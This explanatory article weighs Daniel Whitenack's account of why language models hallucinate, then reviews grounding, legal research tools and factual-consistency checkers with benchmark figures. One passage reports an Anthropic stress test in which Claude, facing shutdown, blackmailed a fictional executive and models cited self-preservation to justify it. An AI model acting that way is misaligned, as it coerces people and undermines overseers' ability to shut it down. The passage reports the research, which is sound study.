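# Daniel Whitenack on why language models hallucinate and how to check their answers

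## Why does Whitenack say that language models hallucinate?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. Output that is false or unsupported but presented as fact, such as an invented reference or a wrong date of birth, is called hallucination. Proposed remedies range from training the models differently to checking each finished answer, and which of them seems sensible depends largely on what one thinks causes hallucination.

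Daniel Whitenack explains that cause to business audiences, and he sells one of the remedies. According to a conference profile, AI Engineer's *Daniel Whitenack*, he earned a doctorate in physics at Purdue University, moved into data science, and applied machine learning to underserved languages at SIL International. He co-hosts the podcast Practical AI with Chris Benson, a research engineer at Lockheed Martin. He is also founder and chief executive of Prediction Guard, which sells software for running AI models privately and securely and gives the podcast operational support. The company released an early version of its product in 2023 and announced $3.7 million in seed funding in May 2025. Part of the software scores how well a model's answer agrees with its source document, and customers who believe that no model can be trusted on its own have a reason to buy such a score. Whitenack's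 account of hallucination therefore needs the same testing as any supplier's description of a problem it earns money by fixing.

### One token at a time

In an episode of Practical AI that he and Benson recorded on 3 July 2025, Whitenack explained at length why language models hallucinate. Benson had brought an example from Sudoku, which he plays competently. In a hard game, he had reached a point where he could find no forced move. He kept hearing that Sudoku can be solved by logic alone, so he sent ChatGPT a screenshot of the board and asked it for a logical next move and an explanation. ChatGPT gave a long, confident answer that was wrong. Over thirty to forty-five minutes, Benson pointed out the error, rephrased the request and tried several of OpenAI's models, but all of them failed.

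Whitenack attributed the failure to how language models generate text. The model takes a prompt, in this case a picture and instructions, and produces the most probable next token. It adds that token to the text and uses the longer text to produce another, repeating this until a special token marks the end. Whitenack stressed that the model never looks up a fact or a strategy in a store of knowledge.

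People in his workshops often ask how such a machine ever gets anything right. He answers that its knowledge lies in the probabilities. Training on text from across the internet, and then on a curated set of example prompts, makes some continuations more likely than others. A model that has processed thousands of sentences naming Paris as the capital of France will give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". In the same way, Benson received text that resembled the Sudoku advice on the internet. Benson agreed that it read well. The general approach tended to be sound, but the statements about his board were often made up.

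Whitenack says, "Literally all these models do is hallucinate." He uses the word more broadly than usual, to cover every output, true or false, because the same process produces both. On this view, the user's job is to make useful output more probable, for instance by pasting in the email they want summarised.

This is a sound description of the mechanism, but it needs one refinement. A model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it often picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. More generally, Kalai and Vempala noted in *Calibrated Language Models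 Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that gives every string of text some probability above zero, as LLMs commonly do, must sometimes produce false ones.

The Sudoku session fits this explanation less neatly. All the digits were in the screenshot, so missing facts cannot have been the main problem. Benson noticed that the models' readings of the board varied, so part of the failure was in turning the picture into numbers. It is unknown how much was in the deduction. Researchers call an answer that contradicts the user's prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues give an example much closer to Benson's than the birthday one. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters.

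### "Thinking" tokens

By mid-2025 several companies offered what they called reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out some working before they answer. Whitenack said these run on exactly the same mechanism as other language models. Their makers have trained them to first generate text that looks like somebody working through the problem, and then generate the answer. He attributed ChatGPT's "thinking" display to interface design. When Benson suggested the term "pseudo reasoning", Whitenack offered "a mimicry". He granted that research had shown that models that write this way give better answers, but he warned businesses against using them for automations because the extra tokens make them slow and costly.

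In the second half of the episode, Whitenack applied his argument to agents, systems in which a model's output triggers other software. He and Benson discussed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which models controlled an email account at a fictional firm. One of them, Claude, found evidence of an executive's affair and a message that the executive would shut the system down at five o'clock, and it wrote a blackmail threat. Whitenack said that a model cannot send an email itself. It can only write a request, which ordinary code that people have connected to it may pass to a mail server. He concluded that "no model is perfectly aligned", meaning that none reliably meets human expectations, and that builders should limit what an agent can access and have a person approve its drafts. He treats hallucination the same way, as a fault inherent in models that calls for safeguards outside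 them.

His retelling of the experiment doesn't fit easily with the word "mimicry". He said that some models acknowledged the ethical problem in their reasoning tokens, justified going ahead by citing their goals and their own preservation, and then chose the harmful option. In telling it this way, he treats the tokens as steps that bear on the choice, which is roughly what "reasoning" ordinarily means.

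### Nonsense in the training text

In *LLM Safeguards*, a talk from a year before that episode that the AI Engineer World's Fair has published as an article, Whitenack (2024) started with the text that models learn from, which contains accurate information, outdated information and confident nonsense. A model asked about the health benefits of eating glass may accept the premise and give an authoritative answer when it should object.

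Bad training text causes some errors, and Kalai and colleagues list this cause as "garbage in, garbage out". A model first learns from a huge body of text, in pretraining, and developers then refine its behaviour in post-training. Developers have had some success against errors from bad text in this second stage, which reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The advice about glass is an error of this kind. A birthday that hardly anyone has written down is a harder case, because cleaner text would not help with it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would still make errors after pretraining on error-free text.

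Their proof goes through a yes-or-no task. Take a pile of texts, half of them valid ones from the training data and half of them errors picked at random, and sort them. Any language model can do the sorting: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| for the number of valid texts, the result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

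The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output above that probability line and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because as long as a gap remains, rescaling the probabilities would bring the model closer to its training text. With δ near zero, the formula roughly means that a model that cannot tell valid text from invalid text will also write invalid text, at about twice the rate at which it misclassifies text.

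Birthdays illustrate the bound. No pattern connects a person's name with a date, so a model that hasn't learned the date can't infer it. There are 364 wrong dates for each person and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", which makes |V|/|E| about half of one percent. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on roughly 20 percent of them or more. The correction terms are small. δ lowers the minimum by the amount of miscalibration, and with a billion training examples the other terms lower it by about one percentage point.

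This derivation does not depend on the model writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, this matters no more than the fact that people speak one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text. Whitenack's explanation is close to this when he says that a model's knowledge lies in probabilities learned from the internet, but less so when he emphasizes predicting the next token.

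The same paper limits the result to base models, which have been through pretraining only. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be of little use, but it shows that a developer can replace wrong answers with refusals. How often a given model refuses instead of answering wrongly depends on post-training, which Whitenack's explanation barely covers.

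### Why some models guess more than others

Developers use post-training to improve models' test results, and most tests reward guessing. Usually a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues found this scoring in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent.

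Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, so this is partly a developer's account of why its own products present guesses as facts. The account is based on an argument about incentives and does not measure how much of any one model's guessing comes from the marking. Unlike Whitenack's account, it predicts that models that write in the same way should guess more or less often depending on what their training rewarded.

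Test results from the autumn of 2026 bear that out. They come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had its own complaint about marking. When it launched its test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, Artificial Analysis (2025) observed that marking without a penalty gives models, and the labs that train them, a reason to attempt everything. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports a "hallucination rate" with an exact meaning:

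wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it can be high even for a model that is right most of the time.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, puts the rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

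These rates are easier to compare as shares of all questions. Argon gets 48 percent right and answers 4 percent of the other 52 wrongly, which is about 2 questions in 100. Carbon gets 58 percent right and a little under 5 percent wrong. For Opus 5.5, the rate and the net score of 48 (right answers minus wrong ones) together imply about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. Someone who can easily spot a bad answer might well prefer Opus, though a hospital pharmacy probably would not. GPT-6.2 Astra is similar to Opus. It is second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, and it guesses on most of what it does not know.

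A low rate does not mean that a model knows a lot, either. In September the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Rates from different versions of the test cannot be compared. Argon's rate was 15 percent in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the earlier set of questions, and dropped to 4 percent after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Rates from the same version can be compared, and they can differ widely even between models from one company. On the earlier set, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a rate of 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

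All of these models predict the next token, so that alone cannot explain a spread from 4 percent to 59 percent. Training must account for most of the spread, though the test results do not show what Google did differently.

Such training can also use information already in the model about whether its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, helped to predict whether its answer was correct. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, the probability the model gave an option matched fairly well how often that option was correct. Afterwards the match was worse. An LLM looks nothing up, as Whitenack says, but the claim that "all these models do is hallucinate"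 leaves out the information its probabilities carry about which answers deserve trust.

### Reasoning models since July 2025

Whitenack's description of how reasoning models work remains accurate. Developers still train them to write out their working before they answer, and Artificial Analysis splits the cost of its tests into reasoning tokens and answer tokens.

"Mimicry" is now a poor description of what reasoning models do, and there was evidence against it even when Whitenack used the word. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that he named, reliably solves the letter-counting problem that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that it spells the word out, checks each letter in turn and arrives at one D. The model counts by generating these extra tokens, which are still probable text. In its more recent launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98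 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of research mathematics, and that it has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. Calling this an imitation of reasoning no longer helps anyone to predict where the model will fail.

His advice against using these models for automations is partly right. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes about 267 seconds to begin its answer at maximum effort and costs $6.24 per task. At low effort, it begins in 3.3 seconds and costs $1.42. Those are averages over demanding test tasks, but a company that sorts thousands of invoices an hour would still want a smaller model. As a general rule, though, the advice is out of date. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon with high reasoning came first on a benchmark of automated work in simulated business software, with a score of 78 percent from Artificial Analysis.

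His caution still holds for factual recall. GPT-6.2 Astra recorded its 59 percent at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. That reasoning helps when the prompt contains all the premises, as Benson's Sudoku board did, but it can't recover a birthday the model never learned.

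## What does supplying source documents fix, and what does it leave open?

A model can give a birthday it never learned if the prompt includes it. In the Sudoku episode of his podcast with Benson, Whitenack called this biasing the model's output and gave the example of asking for a summary of an email. If the email is pasted into the prompt, the most probable text is a summary of that email, whereas without it the model can only summarize some typical message.

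Pasting in a document changes the text the model predicts from, but not the trained model itself. If the message includes a delivery date of 14 March, "14 March" goes from one of hundreds of possible dates to the obvious continuation.

Developers use the term "grounding" for putting source text into the prompt so that the model can base its answer on it. Grounding supplies missing facts, so it helps less with a task like Benson's Sudoku, where the prompt already contained the whole board.

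### Finding the right passage

Pasting text into the prompt works for a single email, but a company with a hundred thousand documents needs software to choose what to include. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Whitenack explained the steps on the Open at Intel podcast, in Intel's *AI Development*, using the example of someone who has loaded all of Wikipedia's material on Linux.

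Suppose the user asks for the date of Linux's first release. The software finds a paragraph that matches the question, often by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and choosing the paragraph whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then copies that paragraph into the prompt with the question, and the model generates an answer from both. Whitenack calls this "naive RAG" because nothing checks the model's input or output. One problem he names is the exposure of private data. A company that retrieves old support tickets may put a customer's address into the prompt, and the model may then repeat it to somebody else.

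Whitenack's main objection in the 2024 talk was that an answer still needs checking even when the model has been given evidence. A person who has read an email can judge a summary of it, but the application that requested the summary receives only text and can't tell a good summary from a bad one. He therefore wants a separate model to compare each answer with its source.

### Four ways a grounded answer can fail

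How much such a comparison could catch depends on what caused the error. For example, a RAG system could get the year of Linux's first release, 1991, wrong in at least four ways.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the answer depart from the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| The software retrieves the wrong passage | The paragraph is about version 1.0, and the model answers 1994 | No |
| The passage is incomplete | The paragraph describes Linus Torvalds's project but gives no date, and the model fills in a year | Yes, even if the year is right |
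| The model misreports the passage | The paragraph gives 1991, and the model writes 1994 | Yes |
| The passage is false | Somebody has changed the article to 1981, and the model repeats it | No |

Whitenack's objection is aimed at cases where the model misreports a passage. It also applies when the passage is incomplete and the model fills the gap with something of its own. It doesn't apply when the model is given the wrong passage or a false one, because the model did follow its evidence. The published version of his talk acknowledges this limit for false sources, noting that a good score means the answer agrees with the source, which may still be wrong.

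### Errors in legal research tools

Legal research companies made much bigger claims for RAG than Whitenack does. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these companies' products and found that each hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions.

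They used 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not select the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The team ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another marker, who had not seen the first scores, scored 48 of the answers again and agreed on 85 percent of them.

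LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI did best, with 65 percent of its answers accurate and 17 percent hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but its rate was that low largely because it refused or gave no sources on 62 percent of questions. Nearly half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination.

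The team also put the questions to GPT-4 without any retrieved documents. Its hallucination rate was 43 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's product appears to run on GPT-4, so the drop from 43 percent to Westlaw's 33 percent is the closest the study comes to a before-and-after measurement of grounding, though a rough one. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably raised its rate. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for error.

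The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so none of these figures is an everyday error rate. The figures also describe products from the spring of 2024, and for that reason LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading them with caution.

The causes of the errors are more relevant to Whitenack's objection than the totals are. In the preprint, Magesh and colleagues (2024) compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each product had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 20 percent of those in Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors, which include misreading a passage, contributed to 28 percent at Lexis+ AI and 61 percent at Westlaw. One answer can have several causes, and the researchers could not see exactly which extracts the model had received, so these percentages are informed guesses. If they are roughly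 right, comparing answers with the retrieved passages would have caught a larger share of Westlaw's errors than of Lexis's.

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. An answer can follow that source faithfully and still be useless. Westlaw's tool made a different kind of error. It reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Comparing the answer with the passage should catch that error.

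In law, a retrieved passage can also be out of date. On another question, Westlaw's tool stated an exception to a rule in wording that matched a Missouri appeals decision. The state's supreme court had since overruled the decision on that point, so checking the answer against the retrieved text would not have caught the error. The tool gave no citation for the exception, and the old case appeared only among the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was hiding citations to overruled cases but keeping the statements that came from them.

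### When the passage does not contain the answer

To identify incomplete passages, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a passage as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient. The definition does not require the passage to be true.

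The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions from three standard test sets by this definition. It was right on 93 percent of 115 examples that people had labelled. In one test set, whose questions require combining several facts, 55 percent of the questions came with insufficient passages.

They then found that even with sufficient passages, models usually gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer, which supports Whitenack's point that good evidence does not guarantee a good answer. With insufficient passages, the models declined more but still often answered wrongly. Retrieved text also made them more likely to answer overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 percent to 19 percent. RAG is meant to cause part of this drop, since the models also got more questions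 right, but many of the extra answers were wrong.

Blocking every answer that comes from an insufficient passage would throw away many good answers, because the strongest models still got 35 to 62 percent of those questions right. Some of those answers came from facts learned in training, and others were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues did better by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and declining to answer when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among those that remained by up to 2 to 10 percent, depending on the model and the test set.

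This check needs only the question and the passage, whereas Whitenack's also needs the answer. The two checks can also give different results. An answer that a model correctly completes from memory would fail a strict comparison with the passage. A hospital might want such an answer to fail if its staff must be able to trace every statement to a document, but for a general help desk the failure would be a false alarm.

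### Have newer models weakened the objection?

The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier. In tests from early 2026, the best models had lower error rates, at least on short documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, tested 35 models whose weights anyone can download. These models matter most for Whitenack's argument because his talk was about open models that companies can run themselves.

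Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn it into documents, so the right answers were known from the start and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions asked about people or things that were not in the documents, or about details that a document left out, so any specific answer had to be a fabrication. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, the length of a short book, the best model fabricated answers to 1.19 percent of these questions, and other strong models did so for 5 to 7 percent. DeepSeek V3, the model that guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday, fabricated answers to about 29 percent.

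Fabrication nearly tripled when documents were lengthened to 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens all 11 models that could take that much text exceeded 10 percent. The change of models may explain part of the rise, because GLM 4.5, one of the best performers on short documents, was not among the 11. It does not explain all of it, because GLM 4.6 was in both groups and its rate rose from 7–9 percent at the shorter length to more than 10 percent.

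Being good at finding facts did not guarantee that a model would avoid fabricating them, either. On the same hardware, Qwen3 235B answered 89 percent of all questions correctly and GLM 4.5 Air 92 percent, but Qwen fabricated answers to 23 percent of the trick questions and GLM to 6 percent. Many businesses set the randomness to zero in the hope of more factual answers. This setting gave the best overall accuracy in about 60 percent of cases, but most models fabricated less at higher settings.

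Some closed models have done well on a narrower measure. For *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), researchers had models explore databases of company filings, hospital records and behavioural data, and counted findings that were true but could not have been derived from the data. Most models had none. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.6 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent. This measures how often a model adds outside knowledge, and leaves out false conclusions a model reached by misreading the data.

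Instructions also help, but they can make a model refuse too often. In the experiments for *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), most models stayed close to the long texts they were given, and telling them not to make anything up brought most of them near a perfect score. Part of ChatGPT-5-mini's high score came from refusing questions it should have answered, because a refusal doesn't contradict the source.

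These tests came before GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose rates may well be lower. The improvement weakens Whitenack's objection for anyone who wants a summary of one email and can glance at the original. It matters less for a company that answers thousands of questions from long manuals. At Roig's best rate, about 12 of every 1,000 customer questions that the manual does not cover will get an invented answer, and the application still cannot identify which ones.

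## How does a factual-consistency check score an answer?

A developer can check for invented answers by asking the same model each question again, or by giving the answer and its source text to a different model. Whitenack (2023) presented both methods in *Controlled and Compliant AI Applications*, a talk to the MLOps Community.

The repeated-sampling check sends a prompt to a model several times, with the randomness turned up so the answers can vary, and takes a majority vote. It suits answers that are single numbers or categories. Longer text is harder to compare because two good answers can use different words, so Whitenack suggested comparing embeddings. The method should expose guesses like the ones DeepSeek-V3 made about Adam Kalai's birthday, which were different each time. It fails when a model gets a question wrong every time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

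The factual-consistency check uses a separate model trained to estimate how well an answer agrees with its source text. Whitenack's example was Inspired Critique, a package from a group at Carnegie Mellon University. It ran on a version of BART, a small language model from 2019.

He then demonstrated his own product on an Instagram post from his wife's candle company. He asked Camel, a model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), how many new products the post mentioned. With both checks on, the software returned 2. When he asked how many giraffes the post mentioned, it returned the error "inconsistent results".

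The wording of the error suggests that the repeated-sampling check stopped the answer, probably because Camel gave different numbers on different attempts. If Camel had answered 2 every time, only the comparison with the post could have stopped the answer, and the demonstration does not show whether it would have. The correct answer to the giraffe question was zero, which the software did not return.

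By his 2024 talk, Whitenack had made comparing the answer with its source central to the design. The application sends both texts to an ensemble, a group of models whose results the software combines, and gets back a score. He named BARTScore and UniEval as relevant research methods. They help explain the approach, but the published version of the talk does not list the models Prediction Guard combines, so its product may work differently.

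### BARTScore: how probable is the answer, given the source?

BARTScore uses a language model's ordinary ability to predict the next token. As Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, describe it, BART reads the source text and then works through the finished answer, giving each token the probability that BART would have written it at that point. The score adds up the logarithms of those probabilities:

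BARTScore = Σ ω_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here x is the source text, y_t is a token of the answer, y_<t is the part of the answer before that token, and ω_t is the token's weight. Yuan and colleagues weight all tokens equally. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the score as an average over the tokens, which makes answers of different lengths easier to compare. A token contributes zero if its probability is 1 and a negative number otherwise, so scores range from minus infinity to zero.

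Suppose a source gives a delivery date of 14 March, and the answer consists of four tokens, "Arrives", "on", "March" and "14". If BART gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the natural logarithms of those probabilities average −0.20. If the last token is "19" instead, with a probability of 0.01, the average drops to −1.26.

The same error is much harder to see in a longer answer. If the other 39 tokens average −0.20, the wrong date lowers the score only to −0.31. A short, correct answer in unexpected wording, with a probability of 0.5 for every token, would score −0.69, which is worse than the wrong answer's score.

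In Yuan and colleagues' tests, BARTScore worked much better on some kinds of text than on others. One test had 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary. A version of BART with extra training on news summaries gave the correct one the higher score 83.6 percent of the time, and people chose it 83.9 percent of the time. On one set of longer news summaries, the scores correlated fairly closely with human judgements of correctness, at 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). On a set of very short summaries, the correlation was only 0.18. BART had generated those summaries, so it may also have assigned high probability to their mistakes when scoring them. Whitenack's warning that probable text can be false also applies to this kind of checker.

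### UniEval: asking for a yes or a no

The other method puts a question to the checking model. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, gave a language model called T5 a summary, its source and a question such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Changing the question changes the quality under test, and one of the qualities is consistency with the source. The score compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

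score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other words and doesn't count toward the score.

To train T5 to recognize inconsistent summaries, Zhong and colleagues altered correct ones by swapping words for their opposites, changing numbers, replacing names and cutting out parts of sentences. UniEval's training therefore included errors like a wrong delivery date. For consistency, UniEval scores each sentence and takes the average, so a long answer can score well despite a mistake. For example, nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86.

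UniEval's scores correlated somewhat better with experts' consistency ratings than BARTScore's did (0.45 against 0.38), but neither correlation was close to 1. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, experts rated a summary about the footballer Harry Kane at 0.25 for consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. UniEval gave it 0.41 and an older checker gave it 0.87.

### From a score to a decision

An application can't act on a score of 0.41 until somebody has chosen a threshold, the score below which it blocks an answer or sends it to a person. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest threshold is 0.5, which Tang, Laban and Durrett used in *MiniCheck* (2024) to decide whether a claim was supported. BARTScore's scale has no lower limit and therefore no midpoint, so a developer has to score answers that people have already labelled and find the threshold that best separates good from bad.

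Prediction Guard lets its customers set the threshold. *Factuality*, a page of its documentation, gives a model a paragraph about California and scores two answers against it. The first repeats the paragraph almost word for word and gets 0.85. The second calls California the smallest state and gets 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 separates them, but a cautious customer who chose 0.9 would block both.

### A small checker or a second large model?

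Many developers check answers with an LLM as judge, which means asking a second general-purpose model whether the first one's answer is right. When someone at the 2024 talk asked how much delay the checks add, Whitenack argued for using a smaller model instead. He estimated that an LLM call takes about four seconds and that a check by a small model on an ordinary processor takes about 200 milliseconds. By those estimates, a judge doubles the wait, while the small model adds five percent. These were spoken estimates, not tied to any particular model, hardware or length of text.

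In another conference talk, *Innovating with local private AI models that lie curse and steal*, Whitenack lists "LLM critics" among his practical tips, so he does not reject judges altogether.

Whitenack's figure of four seconds may be fair for writing a paragraph, but a judge can reply with one word. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) used GPT-6 Astra as a judge. Its verdicts averaged ten tokens, but they did not measure its speed. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 3.3 seconds to start responding at low effort on harder tasks, which suggests that Whitenack's figure could still be about right for a large reasoning model.

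His case is easier to confirm on cost. Tang and his co-authors trained MiniCheck, a checker with 770 million parameters. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they had assembled from ten existing datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. Checking about 13,000 claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

MiniCheck was also nearly as accurate as GPT-4, scoring 74.7 percent to GPT-4's 75.3. These figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. If 90 of every 100 claims are supported, a checker that passes everything is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as random guessing.

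The training data probably explains much of MiniCheck's success. Tang and his co-authors had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim could be supported only by combining two sentences. GPT-4 then rewrote each document without one of those sentences, so that it no longer supported the claim. These examples teach a model to combine evidence from different places, unlike examples made by swapping a name or a number.

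Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) published a much harder test, *FaithBench*, the same year. They collected summaries on which popular checkers disagreed and had people label 660 of them. Almost every checker scored near 50 percent. The best small one, Vectara's HHEM-2.1, scored 55.7 and the best judge, GPT-4-Turbo, 57.7. Choosing disputed summaries was bound to lower the scores of the checkers used to choose them, but MiniCheck was not one of these and its three versions still scored only 50.5 to 55.0. The labellers found the cases hard too, and before they discussed their differences, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

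LLM judges have since improved on those cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84.0 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a prompting method called FaithJudge. GPT-4o reached 79.5 percent with the same method, up from 56.3 percent with the plain prompt that Bao and colleagues used, so better prompting probably accounts for much of the gain. MiniCheck takes no instructions, so its users can't improve it with better prompts.

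Specialised checkers now include decision models, sold by several companies, which choose from a fixed list of answers and attach a probability but write no text. Do Rosario and Atef, who work at CustomGPT.ai, compared one of these, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev scored 73.3 percent and Astra 73.8, which is well within the margin of error. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, 187 times as much. Raising Astra's reasoning effort added 0.3 points to its score.

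Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran a similar comparison on 2,992 claims with two decision models and a general-purpose frontier model, none of which they name. Across all four tests, the best specialised checker came within two points of the best judge:

| Test | Best specialised checker | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, original ten datasets (2024) | MiniCheck, 74.7% | GPT-4, 75.3% |
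| FaithBench, disputed cases (2024) | HHEM-2.1, 55.7% | GPT-4-Turbo, 57.7% |
| 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact (2026) | Jev, 73.3% | GPT-6 Astra at high effort, 74.1% |
| 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact (2026) | Unnamed decision model, 78.7% | Unnamed frontier model, 79.6% |

Despite the near-ties, Jev passed 23.2 percent of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1 percent, a difference that matters a good deal to anyone trying to stop hallucinations. Jev made up for it by rejecting fewer supported claims. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern. Their frontier model caught 79.5 percent of unsupported claims, while the two decision models caught about 67 percent.

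A stricter threshold can narrow the gap, but it leaves most claims to be checked some other way. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, which covered about a third of all claims, Jev passed just 2.1 percent of the unsupported claims in that group. A developer also can't assume that Jev's probabilities are accurate. Of the claims it gave about a 5 percent chance of being supported, 29 percent were supported.

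The best specialised checkers are also no longer small. Of the six with the highest averages on LLM-AggreFact in November 2026, three have 27 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as MiniCheck, and two are of undisclosed size. A model with 27 billion parameters is unlikely to check an answer in 200 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Specialising at that size also raises the score only modestly. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.6 percent for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, and the best specialised model now scores 79.5 percent.

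Judges have drawbacks besides speed and price. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that they may favour their own output, can hallucinate, and produce scores that are hard to reproduce. A company that runs a fixed small checker on its own machines will get the same score for the same pair of texts next year. It can't count on that with a hosted model, because the provider may change or withdraw it.

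### Do several checkers beat one?

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, is an ensemble like the one Whitenack described, but much heavier. It breaks a claim into parts and checks each part with the two decision models. It also uses the frontier model unless both decision models rate the claim as supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only when two models agree.

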